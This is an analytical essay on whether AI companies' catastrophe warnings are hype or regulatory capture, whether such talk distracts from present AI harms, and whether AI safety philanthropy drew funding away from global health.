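Companies might also use fear to achieve regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules that govern them to serve themselves, for example by keeping rivals out. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. The accusation relies on the fact that some costs of regulation are much the same for large and small companies. If a law required every developer to spend $20 million on tests and paperwork, Anthropic would spend about 0.06% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, while a start-up with $10 million in the bank would have to close.

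Other critics suspect that the companies want relief from competition with each other. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that the American giants would love to stop competing with each other and gain protection from China. Breakthrough Journal reports a related suspicion about recent calls for companies to "pace the frontier" by coordinating to slow AI progress. The suspicion is that industry leaders want to slow the enormous spending that their race demands. Motive is particularly hard to judge here, because an executive might ask for the same agreement out of fear of human extinction or concern about computing costs.

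Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, an article in a partisan newsletter, accuses both idealists and companies of wanting to be AI's permanent gatekeepers, but grants that most people who warn about AI risk are sincere. Capture, like diversion, therefore doesn't require anyone to lie. People who honestly think that only careful companies should build powerful AI might support rules that protect those companies from rivals.

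A bill's text is better evidence than speculation about motives. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. He describes it as similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. He found the episode troubling, though he thought Amodei's later response was better than the company's first explanations. A weaker bill fits the suspicion that a company wants lenient rules for itself better than it fits Sacks's charge, which requires rules heavy enough to hurt smaller firms. To test that charge, a reader would need to know whether the draft exempted small developers and which of its duties Anthropic was already performing.

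The accusers have interests too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons to oppose regulation have promoted much of the recent criticism of people who warn about AI. He concedes that well-funded groups also spread the warnings, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. Funding alone doesn't prove a safety advocate or a critic wrong. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an essay hostile to "fear mongering", sensibly concludes that because any particular person's motives are hard to guess, it is usually better to argue about what a policy would do, such as whether it would stifle open-source software.

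### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to the claims that companies talk about extinction to hype their products, distract from present harms or capture regulation. He calls all of them "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

Experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Academics might hope for grants if safety research became a higher priority, but few could expect to profit by overstating the chance of extinction.

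Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full time, and Bengio turned to activism that year. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which is true of Hinton only after he left Google. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Others risked or gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. By the test in the signalling example, these are strong signals, because someone who didn't believe the warnings would have had good reason to keep the shares.

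Alexander's second reason is that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. He points to a 62-page discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and Amodei did not work in technology. By 2017 he worked at OpenAI and told a podcast that he focused mainly on safety, in a team that so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano. He was already worried that companies would race each other and neglect safety, and he hoped to get them to cooperate. He is unlikely to have invented these fears to promote a share sale 13 years later.

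His third reason, close to Yglesias's point about bad messaging, is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, adds that laboratories discourage their own staff from talking about existential risk, mostly through cultural pressure but sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. He argues that a company trying to spread fear for profit wouldn't silence the employees who are most afraid. This is good evidence against a simple publicity campaign but weaker evidence against a controlled one, because a marketing department would prefer a measured warning from the chief executive to an engineer's remark that the company is gambling with people's lives.

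### Does talk of danger cost companies trust?

Safety warnings are a poor way to sell AI if they make the public distrust it. Gioino reports a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 said that AI did more harm than good, up sharply from the year before. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said that they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes, though more of them were using it. Gioino partly blames this distrust on Amodei's constant talk of safety, which implies that AI is unsafe.

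Her main argument is an analogy with airlines, which by the 1930s were keeping any hint of danger out of their advertisements, including mountains, night flights and maintenance work. Pan Am broke this taboo in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people. But the bombing would have damaged Pan Am's reputation regardless of its advertising. The polls can't settle the matter either, because they show that trust is low but not why. Amodei denies that executives' warnings are responsible and blames the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. He has an interest in denying it, but nothing in the polls contradicts him.

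The timing of public concern is slightly better evidence. Mowshowitz quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that the importance voters attached to AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. This was around the time of Coxon's resignation, which suggests that warnings do reach people. But AI's attack on Hugging Face was also in the news, and people may have been reacting to that as much as to any warning.

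Even if warnings reduce trust in AI and hurt the industry as a whole, a single company such as Anthropic could still gain by giving them. The distrust affects every company that sells AI, but the company that gives the warning gets most of the credit for taking the danger seriously. A hospital manager who has just read that AI is dangerous may still need to buy it, and may then choose the supplier that seems most worried.

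### Sincere people under commercial pressure

Like Krueger's, Alexander's evidence counts against the charge of insincerity, but it is much less useful for judging whether companies exaggerate their safety work. Someone who sells burglar alarms may have feared burglars since childhood, and burglary may be common in the town, but the alarms can still be worse than the brochure promises. The more frightened the customers are, the more the seller gains by exaggerating. Sincere fears can also be mistaken. David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, accepts that the people giving these warnings believe them. But in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) says their belief is no reason for anyone else to agree, since nearly the whole AI safety community also belongs to the rationalist community.

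One of Alexander's own examples shows how commercial pressure can override sincere concern about safety. In 2017, Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed to executives that OpenAI could help prevent a catastrophic arms race, perhaps by forming a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. He recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. In Alexander's telling, Amodei led a faction that put safety first, and it usually lost to Brockman's, which put business first. If so, a recruit who joined OpenAI because of Amodei's sincere concern would have worked for a company that usually put business first.

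The pressure tends to grow with the business. Delaney and colleagues left the companies' values out of their analysis, even though concern about large-scale risks had helped to create the laboratories they studied. They did so partly because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice of research, and partly because companies may become more driven by profit as more money is at stake. A laboratory that needs billions of dollars for its next model has to convince investors that it will earn them back. Commercial work can displace safety work even while everyone there still believes in the danger, if the projects that bring in revenue get computers first and those who object most strongly leave.

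Sincere people can also come to see the race itself as safety work, as Seymour pointed out. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises a strategy that he says Alexander wants to keep available. Under this strategy, the responsible companies would build very powerful AI as fast as possible, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin argues that in practice this is almost the same as the plan of people who openly want to dominate the technology, since both groups want to build it first. Staff at a laboratory that accepts the strategy can sincerely describe almost any improvement in its models as a contribution to safety, because every improvement extends the laboratory's lead.

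## Does talk of AI catastrophe crowd out concern for present harms?

When an AI lab describes its lead over rivals as a safety measure, it asks the public to judge it by a danger that hasn't occurred. Critics say such talk draws attention away from the harms AI already causes.

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial against such warnings. The editorial, as excerpted in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argues that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objects that a homogeneous group of executives and technologists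 dominates the conversation. According to Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), the editors wanted Britain's AI safety summit, planned for that November, to include researchers who study present harms and people from the communities most at risk.

### The argument step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned complaints like these into what they call the Distraction Argument. Besides the editorial, they drew on press remarks by Gebru and by Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, and on a 2024 blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad. Thorstad argued that companies talk about existential risk to look safety-minded, and that politicians use it to divert attention from their failure to deal with present problems. The reconstructed argument has two premises:

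1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, lets AI companies frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to focus their bills on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

If both premises are true, it follows that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. The institute's campaigns would look worse if the Distraction Argument were right, which is a good reason to check the paper's examples but not to dismiss them.

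Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues say there is no evidence that talk of extinction caused this growth. They think ChatGPT's success attracted the money and the boom then frightened people. They are probably right about the total, but "no evidence" is too strong, since fear of AI helped to create both OpenAI and Anthropic. They add that investment could also fund work on present harms, which is possible but isn't evidence that it has.

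Swoboda and colleagues' reply about executives is better. Tobacco and energy companies dominated policy debates for years by playing risks down, so rich companies evidently don't need to warn of extinction to gain access to ministers. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that academics, politicians and campaigners signed the 2023 statement, though we can't tell from the signatures whom ministers listened to afterwards.

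They are least convincing on whether companies steer debate towards the future. They cite Google's chief executive, who called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. But a company facing a scandal has to address it, even if it would rather discuss future risks. And a company could warn the public about distant dangers while discouraging its staff from reporting specific ones.

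People who doubt that talk of catastrophe crowds out concern for present harms have their best example among politicians in California. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. He objected that it might hold back the state's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as dangerous. If talk of catastrophe had dominated the state's politics, he would more likely have done the reverse. But the vetoed bill did take up legislators' time, and nobody knows how they would otherwise have used that time.

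Swoboda and colleagues also argue that even if all four effects were real, they wouldn't necessarily cause distraction, because one problem can gain attention without another losing it. Someone who starts to worry about AI may worry about more of the things it does. They argue only against significant distraction, and concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a person worried about present harms might prioritize removing prejudiced material from a model's training data, while a person worried about extinction might think this useless.

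Their reconstruction also makes the argument harder to defend than necessary. Its first premise fails if the critic is wrong about investment, even though any one of the four effects might be enough to distract people. The reconstruction also leaves out the simplest reason to expect distraction, which is that newspapers have limited front-page space and ministers have limited time to read briefings.

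### Why not worry about both?

In *Big bang, low bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2024) accused *Nature*'s editors of forgetting a basic rule of risk management when they called warnings of AI catastrophe "fearmongering": the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Seven people died on Challenger, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill eight billion, so Price thinks the editors needed far stronger evidence before dismissing the warnings.

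Price's rule is a good reply to anyone who wants to ignore catastrophic risk, but it gives no way to divide a budget. He accepts that time and money are finite, and recommends that the same community work on both short-term and long-term risks. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch has a more moderate complaint that his rule doesn't address. The group takes long-term risks seriously, but objects to AGI getting outsized attention when highly capable models already need governing.

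### What happens when people read about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice.

Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. The second read five about its immediate dangers, the third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would not differ between groups.

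Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
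|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
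| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by luck if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four would fall below 0.05 by luck even if the headlines did nothing, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

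If warnings of extinction distracted people from immediate risks, their ratings of those risks should have fallen. Most ratings rose slightly, though only the February rise is statistically convincing. The exception was in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop is small and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger June experiment didn't reproduce it, but that experiment included no Britons, who made up half the May sample, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain.

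The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results. Hoes and Gilardi report finding no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Participants in the June experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

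The experiments have other limits. Participants rated dangers but didn't have to choose between them. They read five headlines once, which is very different from reading years of coverage. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of headlines about extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of reading five more. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a research recruitment website, and balanced the sample by gender and ideology, but it was not a random sample of either country.

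Even so, this is the best direct evidence on individual opinion, and it goes against the critics. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, responded to the paper by publicly saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought events had not shown that AI safety concerns distracted either individuals or the coalitions that influence policy. He also thought the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other despite their reluctance to work together.

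### Laws, searches and followers in 2023

Some evidence from outside experiments comes from the year the *Nature* editorial was published. That December, a writer who worked in AI governance collected five kinds of indicator, which Swoboda and colleagues later relied on. He disclosed that he was closer to the catastrophic-risk camp.

The clearest evidence comes from policy, and it is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical dangers shifts resources and legislative attention, yet she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. At the British summit in November, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt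 with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and domestic processes were better places to deal with bias and misinformation.

The evidence from Google searches is more mixed. A statistical model of searches since January 2022 estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, people and organisations. For most of them, there was no clear effect. For each standard deviation increase in interest in existential risk, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations, interest in copyright fell by 0.3, and interest in "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. The margin of error for AI ethics excluded zero, which indicates a slight distraction from the topic closest to the critics' concern. But the estimates assume that no hidden factor affected both kinds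 of search, which is unlikely in a year when AI was constantly in the news. Total searches for AI ethics rose after the spring.

On Twitter, prominent critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained followers at least as fast during and after the wave of stories about extinction as before it. Foundations also kept making grants to organisations concerned with present harms, including Gebru's institute. The last indicator was a comparison with environmentalism, where concern about climate change might have distracted people from air pollution. Rich countries seem to have taken up climate change after partly controlling air pollution, and people in poorer countries stayed concerned about air pollution, but neither pattern shows what would have happened without concern about climate change.

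These indicators make a collapse of interest in present harms very unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller loss. ChatGPT had made every subject connected with AI more popular, so AI ethics could have gained followers overall while losing some to existential risk. The evidence also covers only a few months, and grant-makers and legislatures often take longer than that to change direction.

A more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Of these experts, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power and 22.1% disinformation. The loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities each got 21.6%. Evenly spread choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the most common choice got only about twice that. Concern about catastrophe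 has not displaced these experts' other concerns, although a question about the next five years favours harms that are already here.

The same survey gives a reason not to assume that the most severe risks cause the most concern. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but only 20th when specialists rated the severity of each risk. One explanation given in the survey is that some risks are more salient to people who don't study them. This could raise concern about a vivid present harm as easily as about a vivid catastrophe.

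### Why institutions can behave differently

Suppose a ministry has ten analysts working on discriminatory hiring software. After meeting the head of an AI company, the minister moves four of them to work on the risk of biological weapons. The public may be as worried about discrimination as before, so a survey would find no distraction, even though work on the problem has lost 40% of its staff. If the minister had instead persuaded the treasury to pay for four new analysts to work on biological weapons, public opinion would be the same, but the work on discrimination would have kept all ten of its analysts.

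In their September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues accept that Hoes and Gilardi's experimental result is evidence against the idea that talk of AI catastrophe distracts individuals. But they say it leaves open who sets institutions' agendas, where funding goes, whose expertise counts and what regulators attend to. They also cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented social, economic and environmental harms. If that is right, institutions can neglect a harm even while the public still worries about it.

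### What Britain's AI Safety Institute stopped covering

Britain is an unusually clear case because its government said in writing that a public body would not focus on bias. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the new AI Safety Institute would explore everything from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. His department said in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

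Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department was addressing bias in other ways. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination, and work on AI assurance, meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. The government was therefore still working on bias after removing it from the institute's remit. Whether that work lost resources depends on what those programmes spent before and after the change, and Kyle gave no figures. Neither he nor his department said how the government would handle misinformation, the other social harm Sunak had named.

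The institute was already working on extreme risks when it dropped bias, so catastrophic risk was not a new priority that displaced bias. The press release from Kyle's department did not mention loss of control over AI. Kyle raised it in a later letter, citing the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, whose early concerns included a present harm, AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Kyle's stated reasons were national security, protection from crime, and the economic growth he hoped would follow if the public trusted AI enough to use it.

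A House of Lords committee had already asked for something similar. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it judged apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Its near-term security concerns included cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. So a body can turn towards present harms and still leave out the ones that worry Gebru and the AI Now Institute.

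Official accounts differ on how much changed. Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". In the written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had always had, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said the focus had been on security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile with Sunak's description, unless the institute never did much of what he promised on bias.

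Fear of catastrophe may have crowded out concern about bias in Britain in 2023, when that fear was at its height and took up most of the discussions of risk at the AI Safety Summit. This is the strongest British example of talk of catastrophe distracting from present harms. But without that fear, the government might not have created the AI Safety Institute, and might have spent the money on something unrelated to AI. To show that bias research lost money or staff, a critic would need evidence that ministers had considered funding it and chose the institute instead.

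Many of those who objected to the AI Safety Institute's rebrand in 2025 wanted to keep the word "safety". In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, experts worried that the government was turning from safety to national security. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change disappointing, and UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) reported the charity's complaint that ministers were lowering their ethical standards. The word "safety" was broad enough to give people concerned about bias a claim on the institute's attention, and the change to "security" made that claim much weaker.

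## Has AI safety drawn money away from other causes?

Crowding out is easier to check among private donors than in Peter Kyle's department. The largest funder of AI safety publishes much of its spending. It also supports global health and animal welfare, which might have lost funding as it turned towards AI.

"AI safety money" can mean charitable grants, public budgets or investment in companies with a reputation for safety, and the sums differ enormously. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main grant-makers. Its figures add up to about $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, compared with roughly $9 million spent by the whole field in 2017. The 2026 total is rough because it includes targets that funders may miss and counts some money twice where one fund gives through another. More than half of it comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose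 main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

Public spending is harder to total because it is often part of larger science and security budgets. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute in 2023. According to Manifund, the institute, since renamed, now has an alignment research fund of over £27 million, with contributions from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation are offering universities awards of about $1.5 million each for research on understanding and controlling AI.

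Investors provide far more money than grantmakers. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, about 44 times the grants listed for all of 2026. Very little of that money is for what a charity would call safety research, since nearly all the company's spending commitments are for computing and infrastructure.

### What would the donors have done otherwise?

When donors give to AI safety, the amount another cause loses is the gift multiplied by the share that cause would otherwise have received. If donors give $100 million and half of it would otherwise have gone to global health, global health loses $50 million. If they would otherwise have kept the money, global health loses nothing. Global health can also gain, as when someone who takes up philanthropy because of AI also gives $20 million to malaria charities.

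A loss of $50 million would be serious. Coefficient Giving says in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that a health grant must now save a year of healthy life for every $100 it spends. At that rate, $50 million would save 500,000 years of healthy life. Whether the donors chose badly still depends on what the $100 million achieves in AI safety, which nobody can measure as precisely.

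Most investment in Anthropic probably took nothing from global health, because the buyers would mostly have bought other shares. The same is probably true of some philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended about $34 million of grants in 2025, 86% of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. He has worried about human extinction for many years, so without AI safety he might have given more to preventing pandemics than to treating malaria. But his fund also opened small rounds for climate change and animal welfare in 2026, so the money could also have gone to causes other than preventing extinction.

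A government that closed its AI safety institute might return the money to taxpayers or spend it on other technology programmes. It would be much less likely to buy mosquito nets for another country. Public spending on AI safety is therefore most likely to take money from other kinds of domestic research, including research on bias.

Good Ventures comes closest to the case where half the money would have gone to global health. It already supports both malaria prevention and AI safety, and for a time its budget had little room to grow. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (March 2025) that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders intended. When a budget is near its ceiling, an extra dollar for AI has to come from something else. A year later, in Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote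 that Coefficient still faced "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds".

### Inside the largest donor's budget

Coefficient Giving's annual spending on AI safety will probably have grown about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation reports spending $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

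Funding for the other causes is harder to track because no single source covers them all. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem MCF 2025 memo* (Moore and Hoeijmakers, 2025) put the organisation's giving at more than $600 million in 2024, and a reader's best guess was $650 million. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) estimated about $1 billion for 2025, with 35% going to global health, 10% to animal welfare and 50% to all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. Moore used Claude to help sort the grants and called the result rough. The nearest figure for global health in 2024 is the $203.4 million that Good Ventures gave for international development, as reported in the OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles*.

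| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | about $650M | about $1B | no final total |
| AI safety | $168M (26%) | $351M (35%) | over $1B expected |
| Global health | about $203M (31%) | about $350M (35%) | $1B to GiveWell's recommendations alone |
| Animal welfare | no comparable figure | about $100M (10%) | growing |
| Biosecurity | $30M (5%) | $65M (7%) | over $150M by September |

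AI's share rose by about nine percentage points between 2024 and 2025, and the increase would be larger using Manifund's wider count of $409 million for 2025. This increase does not seem to have come from global health funding, which grew in dollars and probably held steady as a share, although the 2024 figure leaves out money from Coefficient's other donors and uses the OECD's definition of development.

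The comparison for 2026 changed greatly in July, when Coefficient raised its promise to charities recommended by GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective health programmes, had reported that the original amount was likely to be a little over 10% of Coefficient's giving for the year. As of June, AI safety was receiving several times as much as GiveWell's recommendations.

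Coefficient Giving's reasons for increasing its global health spending in 2026 further complicate the charge of diversion. It expects other donors to give much more to global health in the next few years, and wants charities to grow in time to use the money. It also thinks that powerful AI, if handled safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for health aid later, which is a reason to spend a fixed sum on health sooner. The belief that AI would soon transform the world therefore helped to bring health spending forward. But Coefficient called the increase a one-off surge, and health charities could face a sharp fall in funding if the other donors never arrive.

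Coefficient's minimum standard for health grants is a better test of crowding out than the totals are. If AI spending took money from health, Coefficient would have to reject health projects it would once have funded, and the standard would rise. In July 2026 Coefficient halved the standard, from a year of healthy life for every $50 to one for every $100. That returned it to its 2022–23 level, so it must have risen in between. AI spending may have contributed to that rise, as may anything else that left Coefficient with less to spend on health.

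### Did other donors follow?

Some people within effective altruism also suspected that AI was drawing money away from global health. Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, collected the movement's published grants and thought that this shift was "really taking effect" that year. He withdrew some of his observations after readers supplied missing data. The fuller figures showed GiveWell's funding holding up, though not growing as fast as the movement's total. Published databases easily mislead in this way because a funder may announce a grant months after making it, or never.

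A reader of the same post compared funding in 2022 and 2024. It had fallen by 9% for global health, 13% for reducing long-term and catastrophic risks, and 23% for animal welfare. If AI safety had been drawing money from the other causes in those years, the long-term and catastrophic risks category, which includes it, should have grown. AI could still have gained within that category, and Jacco found that Open Philanthropy's grants for AI had increased while those for other catastrophic risks had stayed about the same. Another reader doubted that funding for those other risks had held steady, because several organisations that study them had shrunk, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

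Unlike Coefficient, other donors in the movement shifted their giving from catastrophic risk toward global health in 2025. By Moore's rough figures, catastrophic risk fell from about 20% to 10% of their giving, while global health rose from about 60% to 70%. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell raised $616 million that year, 49% more than in 2024, mostly because returning donors gave more. Cuts to government aid probably prompted some of those gifts. If AI safety drew any money away from global health, it was too little to stop this growth.

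Smaller programmes may have suffered more. Basnak (2025), who led Coefficient's programme on effective giving and careers, reported that the movement's growing focus on catastrophic risks was making work on global health and wellbeing harder. Projects that recruit people to such work had few other funders. Her account is first-hand, since she funded such projects, but she gave no estimate of the money lost.

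Some effective altruists have the opposite complaint. In *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, Dalva called the extra money for GiveWell a bad decision because he expected donations to do more good in fields such as AI and biosecurity. He also reported that Moskovitz had confirmed that budgets were "surging" in every category. When every budget grows, critics on either side can claim that funding for their own cause should have grown faster.

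Coefficient Giving said that its AI work in 2026 was limited more by staff time than by money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, describes dozens of other philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance but have too few advisers to find projects. The post may overstate the shortage because it is meant to attract applicants. If it is right, though, some of the money set aside for AI safety is sitting idle, and causes that could spend it now are temporarily losing out.

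### Who pays for work on present harms?

Gebru's complaint was more about other uses of AI research than about malaria, and the funding gap there is wide. The MacArthur and Ford foundations support Humanity AI, a coalition of funders concerned with AI's effects on democracy, work, education, the arts and security. MacArthur Foundation's *10 million to advance AI by and for people* reports that the coalition plans to spend more than $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $8 million for 12 organisations working on subjects such as workers' rights and journalism, and $10 million for an open call. Coefficient granted $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which is more than Humanity AI plans to spend in an average year.

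The gap doesn't show that one side took the other's money. MacArthur and Ford could pay for research on workers' rights whether or not Moskovitz funded AI safety. Their coalition may also have benefited from public alarm about AI. But if a donor came to AI philanthropy undecided between catastrophic risk and present harms, and chose catastrophic risk because its advocates were better organised, work on present harms lost a grant.

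Some grants also serve both kinds of concern. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertises $10–30 million from Coefficient for research and policy on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. A critic could see this as a concession to present harms, or a defender could cite it as evidence that there was never much of a divide. Humanity AI lists security among its subjects, so its $500 million isn't all for the harms that worry Gebru.

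### Anthropic's first investors and the fall of FTX

Gebru wrote in her Wired article that Anthropic had received $704 million, mostly from billionaires linked to effective altruism. The total matches the company's funding rounds in 2021 and 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried's businesses supplied about $500 million (71%), so her claim is correct even without counting the money from Tallinn, who led the first round, or Moskovitz, who took part in it.

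But these were investments, and investors expect their money back. In 2024, the administrators of Bankman-Fried's bankrupt exchange, FTX, sold its stake for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors. If he had stayed solvent and kept his promises to give his fortune away, the profit could have paid for more philanthropy of every kind. His investment is therefore poor evidence that charities lost $500 million. FTX's customers, whose deposits Bankman-Fried had misused, stood to lose the most.

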